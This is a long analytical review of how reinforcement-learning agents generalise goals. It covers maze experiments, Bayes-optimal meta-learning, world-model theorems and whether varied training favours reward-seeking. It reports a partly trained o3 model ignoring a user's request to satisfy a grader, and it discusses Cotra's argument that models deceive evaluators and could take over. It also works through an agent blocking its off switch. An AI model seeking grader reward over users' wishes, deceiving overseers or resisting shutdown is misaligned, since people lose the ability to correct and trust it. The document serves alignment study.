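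*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measures what agents learn and tries to predict it from their training. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes. In each maze, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching an object and −0.1 for every other step. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The other 96 began as copies of those twelve and then trained on a second object, which was red or black.

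The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They added a color and two shapes that no agent had trained on, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes with each pair. Training had not rewarded the agents for preferring either object in these pairs, so choosing either one, or neither, was consistent with the training rewards.

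To test whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. The difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent should choose one over the other. For example, if an agent chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C three times as often, it should choose A over C nine times as often. An agent with arbitrary preferences for each pair would often break this rule.

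The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time, averaged over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with an extra, irrelevant object in the maze. The average excludes pairs in which the agent had little or no preference.

Coherence in this sense doesn't require planning, because an agent that steers toward anything red or cross-shaped would also be coherent. The agents didn't favor objects in general, since most objects scored below reaching nothing. This is a little surprising, because in a maze with a single object, "go to the object" earns the same reward as "go to the red cross" and sounds simpler. The agents had mostly learned something narrower, tied to particular colors and shapes.

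Shape usually mattered more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It gives each color and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its color's value and its shape's value. When an object is the only one in the maze, the predicted probability that an agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The method simulates each stage of training by adjusting these values to make the agent more likely to reach its goal object, until that object's value approaches a ceiling. In the fitted version, the ceiling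 is about 1.4, which corresponds to reaching the object about 80% of the time.

A simplified version, in which every color and shape starts at 0 and learns equally fast, gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

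After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red. The second stage adds only another 0.7, which red and cross share equally, so cross gains half as much as it would have alone, while diamond keeps its value. In this version, the agent would choose a red diamond over a red cross about 59% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the red cross.

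The real agents showed the same pattern. When a feature was repeated, they preferred it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training made a substantial difference only when the two goals shared a feature. Animals learn in a similar way. A rat that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

The full method lets features be learned at different speeds and influence one another. It uses the same 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents, each of which has a network with 4.8 million weights. In 87.71% of cases, excluding near-ties, it correctly predicts which object an agent reaches more often, compared with 77.28% for a version that uses only the last stage of training. Also excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers these figures to 79.03% and 71.69%.

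These percentages come from the data the researchers used to fit the method, but the method did almost as well on agents left out of the fitting. On a measure of error where random guessing scores 0.368 and lower is better, it scored 0.151 on the fitted agents and 0.153 on the others. Fitting separate scores to each agent's own choices reduced the error to 0.092, so the training history doesn't fully explain the agents' choices. A version that ignores the order of the two stages scored 0.153 on the fitted agents, so the order made little difference overall.

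These results are evidence against the idea that anything can happen where training didn't constrain the policy. A few scores summarize the networks' choices, and the training history largely predicts them, whereas a lookup table could have held any preference for each pair of objects. The results also count against the assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's proof that goals are drawn uniformly, because these agents' preferences for new objects depended on familiar colors and shapes.

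Two agents can finish training on the same object and then make different choices because they started with different ones. These results are equally hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent simply pursues the goal it trained on. If only the latest goal mattered, knowing about the earlier stage wouldn't improve the predictions.

Such predictions may not hold for other networks. Brown and Young used one algorithm, one type of network and one random seed for each training sequence, and they attribute the importance of shape to that type of network. Langosco and colleagues' agent used the same algorithm and a related type of network, but it preferred color to shape, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Predicting a new agent's goal may therefore require measurements on similar agents.

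### Goals without power

These agents had no opportunity to gain power over anyone. None of the games had an off switch, and reaching an object in Brown and Young's mazes ended the episode, so no choice of object gave the agent more options later. The experiments can show that a learned goal carries over to new situations, but not that pursuing it leads an agent to avoid shutdown.

The keys and the trees come closest to fitting the theorems, because both are resources, but neither case fits well. An optimal agent gathers resources when they help it earn more reward later. The agent in Keys and Chests gathered keys it had no use for, and the detours lowered its discounted return. The tree-chopping agent destroyed the source of its own future rewards. Both kept doing what had earned reward earlier in training. If larger systems generalize this way, whether they resist shutdown may depend more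 on what their training happened to reward than on whether staying on would help them. They might resist shutdown when resisting gains them nothing, or accept it when resisting would serve their goal.

The goals were also simple enough for researchers to list the likely candidates in advance, such as a corner, a color or a kind of object. A system that understands what shutdown is could generalize using concepts that no maze agent could represent. Each agent trained on only one kind of task, in which following a visual cue was nearly always good enough, so the experiments don't test whether broad training would rule out such narrow policies.

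## What broad and varied training makes optimal

Defenders of the inference from optimality to power-seeking expect varied training to leave advanced AI systems few shortcuts like the mouse's corner. The policy that does best across very different tasks must work out where it is, predict the results of its actions and choose actions that serve its goal. If it does the same in an unfamiliar building, premise 2a is roughly true of it.

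### Why stored answers run out

The corridor had 36 states, so a table could easily hold an action for each. Suppose instead that every training episode takes place on a new floor plan of 20 by 20 squares, each open or blocked at random. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ such plans, or more than 10¹²⁰. No network could store a route for each, so it has to compute the route from what it observes. A simple rule, such as keeping one hand on the wall, will still get a robot out of many mazes, but often by a detour, and with a discount factor of 0.9 each wasted step reduces the return by a tenth. Only a policy that finds the shortest route on every plan is exactly optimal. If the task changes too, with cans to collect in one episode and doors to close in the next, the policy must also keep track of what it is supposed to achieve.

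Ngo and colleagues call the goals that might result *broadly scoped*, meaning that they apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. Very broad training could produce such goals directly, but Ngo and colleagues think it more likely that policies will generalize beyond their fine-tuning tasks. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A more advanced model might similarly keep following instructions on tasks that take much longer, or allow more ambitious strategies, than those in its training. They also suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English".

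Simplicity is an uncertain guide, since Brown and Young's maze agents learned to favor particular colors and shapes when "go to the object" would have earned the same reward. Ngo and colleagues also argue, without relying on simplicity, that developers may train directly on long, open-ended work such as scientific research or running an organization. They cite the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a rational agent wouldn't keep its goal within limits, since even when it is almost sure that it has succeeded, it can make larger and larger plans to raise the probability slightly.

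### Memory and the Bayes-optimal policy

In the notation used earlier, training on many environments maximizes

J(π) = Σ p(E) · J(π; R, E)

where the sum runs over the training environments and p(E) is the share of episodes that take place in E. If the policy could see at once which environment it was in, it could be optimal in each one separately. Often it can't, and then it has to rely on what has happened so far in the episode, which takes memory.

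Suppose each training building has two chutes, A and B, and only one leads to the bin with the sensor. Chute A is the right one in 70% of buildings. The robot drops ten cans per episode. The sensor registers three in four of the cans that go down the right chute, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each can registered. In 1,000 episodes that begin with a drop down A, the sensor will register the first can in about 525 and not register it in about 475. Of those 475, about 175 are in buildings where A was right and the sensor failed, and 300 are in buildings where B was right. Switching to B after the first can goes unregistered therefore earns more on average than staying with A, so training reinforces switching.

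Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, also gives B a probability of 300/475, or 63%. The robot never has to apply the formula, because the training episodes that share a history already contain the possible buildings in the right proportions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) bases its theory on this observation and shows that a system with memory, trained on tasks drawn from a distribution, can behave as if it were updating probabilities without being programmed to. A policy with the highest expected return over a distribution of tasks is called *Bayes-optimal*.

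Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks behave optimally in practice. They used ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with two slot machines, all simple enough that the best strategy could be calculated. After training on episodes of 20 steps, small networks with memory were almost indistinguishable from the optimum in their predictions and winnings. Training runs that differed early on converged to nearly the same behavior. The researchers could also translate between a network's internal state and the tallies used in the optimal strategy, such as the wins and losses on each machine, and still get nearly the right outputs.

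All this supports the diversity reply, but "optimal" still refers to the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true environment is one of those the system trained on. Suppose a customer's building has two chutes and neither leads to a sensor. Training gave that possibility zero probability, so the robot keeps dropping cans down one chute or the other, as if one of them had to be right. More generally, *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as acting in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, whereas people tend to become more careful when they realize how little they know.

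If both chutes lead to sensors, the robot may get a reward from A and then one from B, which could not have happened in any training building. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, and the training objective doesn't constrain what the robot does after such a history, just as it doesn't constrain behavior in states that training never visits. How badly a network copes with such histories is an empirical question. The slot-machine networks still did well over 30 steps, but *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that every model it tested got worse as sequences grew longer than those in training.

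### What broad competence requires

Several theorems support the claim that a broadly competent policy must contain a model of its world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorems, it means an estimate either of how the environment's variables influence one another or of the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

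Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision after learning how its situation has changed. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases but has side effects, and have to make good decisions without trial and error. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of such changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. When the regret is small, the model's error shrinks in proportion to it.

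The proof works by finding mixtures of changes at which the best decision flips. Suppose one change makes surgery better than medication by an unknown amount, and another makes it worse by a known amount. If the agent switches to surgery when the mixture reaches 25% helpful change and 75% harmful change, the unknown amount must be three times the known one. Asking enough questions of this kind recovers the whole model. The theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's decision affects its environment, such as MDPs in which an action leads to a new state, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these MDPs.

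Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent receives its goal as an input, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". A goal of depth n has up to n parts to complete in order. The agent counts as competent to depth n if its chance of achieving each such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

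√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.22.

For example, suppose a robot on a slippery floor is given a goal it can meet in either of two ways: slip at most k times in the next 100 steps, or slip more than k times. The robot has to choose one at the start, and a competent robot will choose the likelier one. The value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often it expects to slip. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, although every agent failed completely at some goals.

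Agents whose goals concern only the next state are an exception, because they can be optimal for every such goal without their choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to partially observable environments and to less general agents.

In these proofs the agent knows which goal or change it faces. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a policy that is nearly optimal in both must arrive there with different memories, so a policy that reacts only to its current state can't succeed in both. Suppose two buildings require different turns at the same doorway, which every good policy reaches after two steps. A wrong turn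 there lowers the return from that point by 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and a policy comes within 0.05 of the best return in both buildings. The distributions of its memories at the doorway in the two buildings must then differ by at least 0.75, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

### A model that serves any goal

The theorems make it harder to dismiss a broadly trained policy as a set of reflexes, but they don't show what it will pursue. In the 2025 theorem, the goal is given to the agent from outside, and the same agent must be able to bin the can, hide it or leave it alone. Richens and Everitt likewise point out that one causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective in the same environment. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

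Varied training does narrow down the goal in another way. Richens and colleagues note that identifying an agent's reward function requires knowing its optimal policy in several environments. Each new training environment can therefore rule out some of the compatible goals that Krakovna and Kramar count, but it can't rule out a goal that differs from the intended one only in situations that none of the environments contain.

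The 2025 theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. But its definition of competence still applies, and suggests an argument for expecting shutdown avoidance that doesn't involve counting reward functions. Suppose the robot's assigned goal is to get a can into a bin, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, unless it blocks the switch. It succeeds with probability 0.95 if it blocks the switch and 0.475 if it doesn't. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to succeed with probability at least 0.855, so it has to block the switch at least 80% of the time.

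The diversity reply could establish little more than this. Even this assumes competence in buildings with working off switches, which is the point in dispute if training had none. It also depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is "get the can into the bin, or stop when someone switches you off", leaving the switch alone succeeds with probability 0.975 and blocking it succeeds with probability 0.95. The optimal policy now accepts shutdown, but an agent with a tolerance of 10% might still block the switch.

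### Agents in generated worlds

DeepMind tried broad training on a large scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground where a program generates the terrain, objects and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that, after playing about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, could make progress in nearly all of the new games they were given, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they didn't know what to do, they often moved objects around until something worked.

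A later agent, AdA, had more memory and faced tasks with hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that AdA worked out what to do in a new task over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. Training on a larger pool of tasks helped. This adaptation resembles Bayes-optimal behavior, though the setting is far too complicated for anyone to calculate the optimum.

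XLand is good evidence that variety produces competence in new situations, but weaker evidence about goals, because the agents received a description of the goal in each game. The new games also came from the same kind of generator as the training games, so they recombined familiar elements. An agent that had learned to pursue the stated goal only inside XLand would have done just as well in them.

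### Uncertainty that training never exposes

Even a varied training set is finite, and a policy can overfit to its environments. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so relying on the map is optimal. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would work better.

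In a simple version of the problem, an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and continues with the same picture until it guesses correctly or has used 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures, the agent gave the same label at every step for a given picture. This does no harm on the training pictures, but when the agent's first guess about a new picture was wrong, it kept repeating the mistake.

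If a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4, an agent that always guesses "shirt" has an average loss of 8, because it is wrong 20 times when the picture is a coat. An agent with memory can guess "shirt" and then "coat", for an average loss of 0.4. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random each time. Ghosh and colleagues show that its ideal odds are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, here about 55 to 45, which gives an average loss of about 0.98. All three agents could have a perfect score in training. More training on the same pictures would never favor the agent that changes its guess, because an agent that knows all the answers never needs to change its guess.

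Each new picture, zoo or maze therefore has a hidden fact about it, as the chute building did, even if a perfectly informed agent could see everything it needed. The Bayes-optimal response is to act well on average over all the environments that fit the training data. Training a policy to be optimal in its training environments is a different objective, and sometimes a worse one. An agent trained with PPO on only 50 mazes got worse at new mazes as training went on, and ended below its untrained performance. A method that trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalizes disagreement between them avoided this decline. With 200 levels, it beat PPO in three of four games.

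Training in more environments reduces the problem, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that with enough zoos the robot would learn to read maps. Even then, the policy that is best under uncertainty may not be optimal in any particular environment. In one of their examples, an agent without memory is equally likely to be in either of two environments. One button earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, another button does the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0. Doing nothing is best on average, even though one of the buttons would earn more in each environment. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about policies that are optimal for a known environment, so it doesn't directly describe a policy that hedges like this.

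### What the last two percent are worth

A narrow rule can fail somewhere in a broad distribution and still lose very little return. If a proxy goal, as in the misplaced cheese example, conflicts with the intended one in only 2% of levels, a policy that pursues the proxy with perfect skill loses at most 2% of the maximum return, provided that returns are never negative and the best possible return is the same in every level. A policy that pursues the intended goal but wastes one step in every level loses 10% if the discount factor is 0.9, so its return is clearly lower.

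A policy at the exact optimum has neither fault, but real training stops earlier. Until most of the clumsiness is gone, the policy gains more from improving its skill than from correcting its goal. The coin and cheese experiments showed that the timing of this correction varies a good deal. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that a policy could learn the goal that correlates most consistently with reward, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't. Such a policy could be exactly optimal in the 2% of levels as well, but still pursue the proxy goal when a conflict looks different from those it met in training.

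The 2% figure also depends on the limits placed on returns. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal in almost every environment and still do worse than random. If pressing a button earns 1 per turn in 98% of environments and loses 100 in the rest, always pressing it loses 1.02 per turn on average, while pressing it at random half the time loses only 0.51. Developers can use this effect against a proxy goal, since a penalty of 49 in the levels that expose it would cancel everything it earns in the others. But they would have to know which levels those are, and the policy has had little reason to avoid a rare case that is disastrous in deployment if training scored it as a mild failure.

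### All computable environments

Even an agent that covers every environment a computer could simulate needs a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each environment before seeing any evidence. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is Bayes-optimal over all these environments, but only relative to its prior. Ortega and colleagues use the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 to illustrate what a prior does. The next number could be 29, because the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 29 for t = 1 to 5. We expect 5 because we consider simple rules more likely.

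AIXI's prior gives more weight to simpler environments, meaning those with shorter programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of language can determine what the agent does. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward doesn't fall too close to zero. The prior puts most of its weight on environments where an agent that departs from the policy never receives reward again.

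Suppose an agent earns 1 per turn in its charging dock, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that staying has a return of 10. It believes there is a 99% chance that leaving the dock ends all reward and a 1% chance that leaving doubles it, so leaving has an expected return of only 0.2. The agent therefore stays and never learns that leaving would have doubled its reward. Leike and Hutter also consider *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so this kind of optimality doesn't rule out any behavior.

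Nobody would choose such a prior, and an agent that kept exploring would soon discover its mistake. In a trained system, though, the training frequencies take the place of the prior, and some of them may be just as lopsided. If leaving the test area always ended a training episode without reward, the Bayes-optimal policy is to stay inside, in deployment as well as in training. Developers might welcome that mistake, but the same mechanism would also preserve mistakes they don't want.

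### What varied tasks have in common

A critic of the diversity reply can therefore grant that training will be very broad and still ask what all the tasks share. A program that varies 20 features of an environment, with two settings for each, generates about a million kinds of environment. If a 21st feature also has two settings but never changes, training covers at most half of the possible kinds, however thoroughly it varies the first 20, and deployment may lie entirely in the other half.

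Training tasks for AI systems share some features simply because they are used for training. They are graded, and they end after a limited time with limited resources. They usually take place in a simulator or a sealed-off computer, where mistakes don't hurt anyone and the next episode starts afresh. A deployed system may work for months on tasks that nobody scores, with lasting effects. A goal that agrees with the intended one whenever the training conditions hold can survive training, however varied the tasks themselves are.

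Variety may strengthen some unintended goals. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to break many accidental links between reward and features of the environment, but not all. Resources are useful in most real-world tasks, so broader training rewards acquiring them more consistently. A policy could come to value resources for their own sake, as people came to value social approval because it helped their ancestors. The agent that collected keys it couldn't use learned something similar from a single game.

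Developers can vary some of the shared features. They can add off switches to the training environments and reward the policy for leaving them alone, or give it tasks of very different lengths. Training directly on the most ambitious tasks may be impractical, because a half-trained system could do damage while it learned. Ngo and colleagues suggest that developers might instead use records of human behavior, or give broad instructions in ordinary language. Grading is harder to vary, because the policy learns nothing from an episode whose reward doesn't depend on its actions. Developers can only hide the grading, which becomes harder as policies get better at telling training from deployment.

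Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text, covers many more situations than reinforcement learning. The text describes ungraded work, lifelong projects and irreversible mistakes, so these situations aren't wholly new to the model even if reinforcement learning never includes them. InstructGPT, for example, was trained to follow instructions in English but also followed them in French, presumably because it had already learned French from text. It also gave competent answers to questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues conjecture that this was goal misgeneralization. If they are right, the model's ability to follow instructions carried over to both French instructions and harmful questions, but it behaved as its developers intended only with the French instructions.

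## Whether varied training favors seeking reward

Training tasks can differ in almost every way, but they all have a grader. A policy that works out what the grader rewards and then does it can use the same strategy on all of them. So if varied training produces a general goal, that goal might be reward rather than what the developers intended.

### Policies that earn the same score

Suppose developers train a language model on thousands of programming tasks. A program runs hidden tests on each answer and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The trained model might try to write the code the user asked for. It might instead have learned many local habits, such as checking for empty inputs, with no overall aim. Or it might predict what the tests check and write code that passes them. If the tests accept exactly the programs that do what the user asked, all of these policies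 can earn the maximum reward, and more training on the same tasks won't distinguish between them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that want the grader's approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification, but not models that merely earn a lot of reward. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. To satisfy the grader, the model disregarded the user's request.

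Errors in grading give reward-seeking an advantage. If the tests for 2% of the tasks accept only a wrong answer, a model that always writes correct code gets an average reward of at most 0.98, while a model that can tell what the tests accept can get 1. Here the intended goal loses reward, whereas in the earlier example the proxy goal lost reward because it conflicted with the intended one in 2% of levels.

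### The training game

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra used this advantage to argue that training could lead to AI takeover, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagines a company that trains a single model on a very wide range of computer tasks, using human judgments as rewards. The model learns that it is in training, who scores its work, and what those people tend to believe. It can then "play the training game" by doing whatever will score best. Usually that is honest, helpful work. But people have biases and make mistakes, so a model that is honest only when honesty scores best will sometimes outscore one that is always honest.

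The company can penalize each deception it discovers, but this also rewards the model for predicting more accurately which deceptions people will discover. Cotra assumes that the company takes only fairly obvious safety measures and that this way of training continues to work as models become much more capable. The argument would be weaker if the company could check answers more reliably than the model could predict the checks.

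Paul Christiano made a shorter version of the case in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. Christiano argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions because it expects them to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favor choosing actions this way.

Turner's essay replies to this kind of argument. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training that selects for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. High reward alone gives no reason to think the agent cares about reward rather than something that always accompanies it. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such.

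Turner also expects an agent to acquire other aims first. A robot that already cares about putting trash away could foresee that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about, and that less trash would then get put away. It would have a reason not to press the button. Turner allows that a broad curriculum might make a difference, because writing sonnets and solving mazes could both reinforce thoughts about reward, while each would reinforce its specific skills only in its own setting. But the same curriculum would also reinforce doing the rewarded activities.

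Turner's reply works when reward and task completion always go together. When the grader makes mistakes that the model can predict, selecting for reward no longer selects equally strongly for completing the task. Christiano's argument is better in that case, but it still requires reward-focused reasoning to occur at least occasionally, since policy gradients can strengthen only what a policy sometimes does. A trash robot with no concept of a grader may never reason this way. A language model, however, has already been trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay mentions this complication but doesn't analyze it.

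The writer Gwern objects to a different part of Turner's case. Turner restricts the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without planning ahead. Gwern argues that a simple training method can still produce a network that does its own planning or learning. In one example, a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. If the network has no memory, it learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it forever, even if someone swaps the levers after training. A network that remembers its past rewards can learn to change levers after a few failures without any further change to its weights, much as the robot with two chutes switched after an unregistered can.

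Gwern is right that the training algorithm's simplicity doesn't limit what the trained network can pursue. But the lever network might use payouts only as evidence about which lever is good. It need not have payouts as a goal, or do anything to obtain them apart from pulling levers.

### Reward-seeking against local habits

The 2026 forum post *Physics of RL* turns the dispute into a small mathematical model. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts that do, S their average reward, and L the average reward of the other attempts, which rely on local skills. In a plain policy gradient, the pressure on the log-odds of reward-seeking is proportional to

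p(1 − p)(S − L)

The last factor is the *skill gap*. Reward-seeking becomes more common when the gap is positive and rarer when it is negative. In the model, both kinds of attempt can also improve with practice, each at a rate called its *learnability*, and the kind that occurs more often gets more practice.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over local skills in two ways. It can start with an advantage and spread before the local skills catch up, or it can start even with them and pull ahead by improving faster with practice. If the local skills catch up early, the pressure toward reward-seeking disappears, and the model may keep relying on those skills even after infinitely long training.

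Training in several environments also involves *transfer*. Reasoning about reward in one environment makes such reasoning more common in others, and practicing a skill in one can improve it in others. When all the environments are alike, the equations are the same as for a single environment, but learning is faster.

A simplified calculation shows why the number of environments can matter. Suppose a model starts out seeking reward in 1% of its attempts, and this earns 0.2 more reward than local skills do until the local skills catch up at step 50. A rare strategy spreads slowly at first because the model seldom uses it. If p is the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, each step raises p by only about 0.2p². Starting from 1%, reward-seeking would take roughly 500 steps to become common, and the local skills would catch up well before then. If each additional environment adds a tenth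 of the original learning speed, about 90 environments would make reward-seeking spread ten times as fast, so it would become common by about step 50. Starting from 0.1%, it would need to spread a hundred times as fast, which would take about 1,000 environments.

*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship in its simulations. When reward-seeking starts out rarer, more environments can compensate, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also stresses that what a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first.

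The calculation assumes that the local skills don't transfer at all. If they transferred as well as reward-seeking does, they would also improve ten times as fast with 90 environments. They would then catch up by step 5, and the extra environments would make no difference.

The post then simulates environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones and random variation in starting skills and learning speeds. Training on more environments still favors reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers no worse than the direct skills. This is presumably partly because a strategy that wins in some environments can spread to others where it would have lost without that transfer.

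The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. Attempts fall into two classes, and reward-seeking is a single quantity. Both classes can eventually reach a perfect score, getting better at one never helps with the other, and transfer effects add up. Training runs on all environments at once, although the post reports similar results when the environments get progressively harder. The model must be able to infer what the grader rewards, and training can't penalize long reasoning, because that would discourage thinking about the grader at all. One commenter wanted the post's analysis to include how hard skills are to acquire. If reward-seeking allows one skill to replace many, it might become dominant however rare it is at first, but if it needs every local skill anyway, it might not be worth learning.

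Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, provide some evidence of a positive skill gap in a real model. Suppressing the model's internal representation of its grader lowered the reward it earned in training. The suppression might have disrupted other useful reasoning, so the size of the drop isn't a reliable measure of the gap.

The toy model's main weakness as an argument for reward-seeking is that its equations would apply just as well to other general strategies. *Physics of RL* itself suggests using them for power-seeking, and a commenter points out that arithmetic generalizes well without being a form of reward-seeking. Asking what the user wants is also useful in nearly every environment. If we relabel p as the share of attempts that involve asking this, the same calculation predicts that varied training will favor trying to help the user. Variety is therefore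 a reason to expect general strategies to beat local habits. To predict which general strategy wins, we need to know which one starts out more common, earns more reward or improves faster. Grading errors are the main reason to think reward-seeking earns more.

### Traits that spread with reward

The same reasoning can cover traits of any kind, including ones that do nothing to earn reward. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers mention the grader, and these earn 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for the rest. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 20% to about 26%. Biologists describe such changes with the *Price equation*, which in its simplest form is

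change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

In the example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.54 gives a change of about 0.06. This calculation quantifies Turner's point about correlates, since a harmless habit, such as opening with a particular phrase, would spread by the same amount if it appeared in the same answers.

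*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a small policy stored as a table. The researchers trained it with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They kept the reward function the same and varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the quality that earned reward. Traits became more common when that correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes.

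*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible for a bad trait rather than only suppress the trait. The researchers report that experiments with several training pipelines support the framework.

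Adding environments without adding compute could be one such pressure, because each environment then gets less training. If a million training episodes are split evenly over ten environments, training can reinforce each local habit in up to 100,000 episodes. With 10,000 environments, that number falls to 100, while training can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere in all million. If the developer also lengthened training to match, it could reinforce local habits as much as before. Like the toy model, this reasoning applies to any general strategy, including following the user's intentions.

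### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues devised a way to measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and seeing whether its behavior changes. Simply stating the grader's preferences in a prompt didn't work well. Some models treated the conflict between what users wanted and what the grader rewarded as a test, and at least one chose what the users wanted because it expected that choice to be rewarded.

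The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so that a model couldn't just imitate what it read. Most of the preferences were about programming style choices with no right answer, such as using single or double quotation marks around text.

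A change in style after this training would still be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. So the researchers gave the model *contrastive* beliefs, in which the grader and another party want opposite things. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers a feature f and users prefer the alternative, and another copy to believe the reverse. The *grader gap* is

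gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − rate of f (grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

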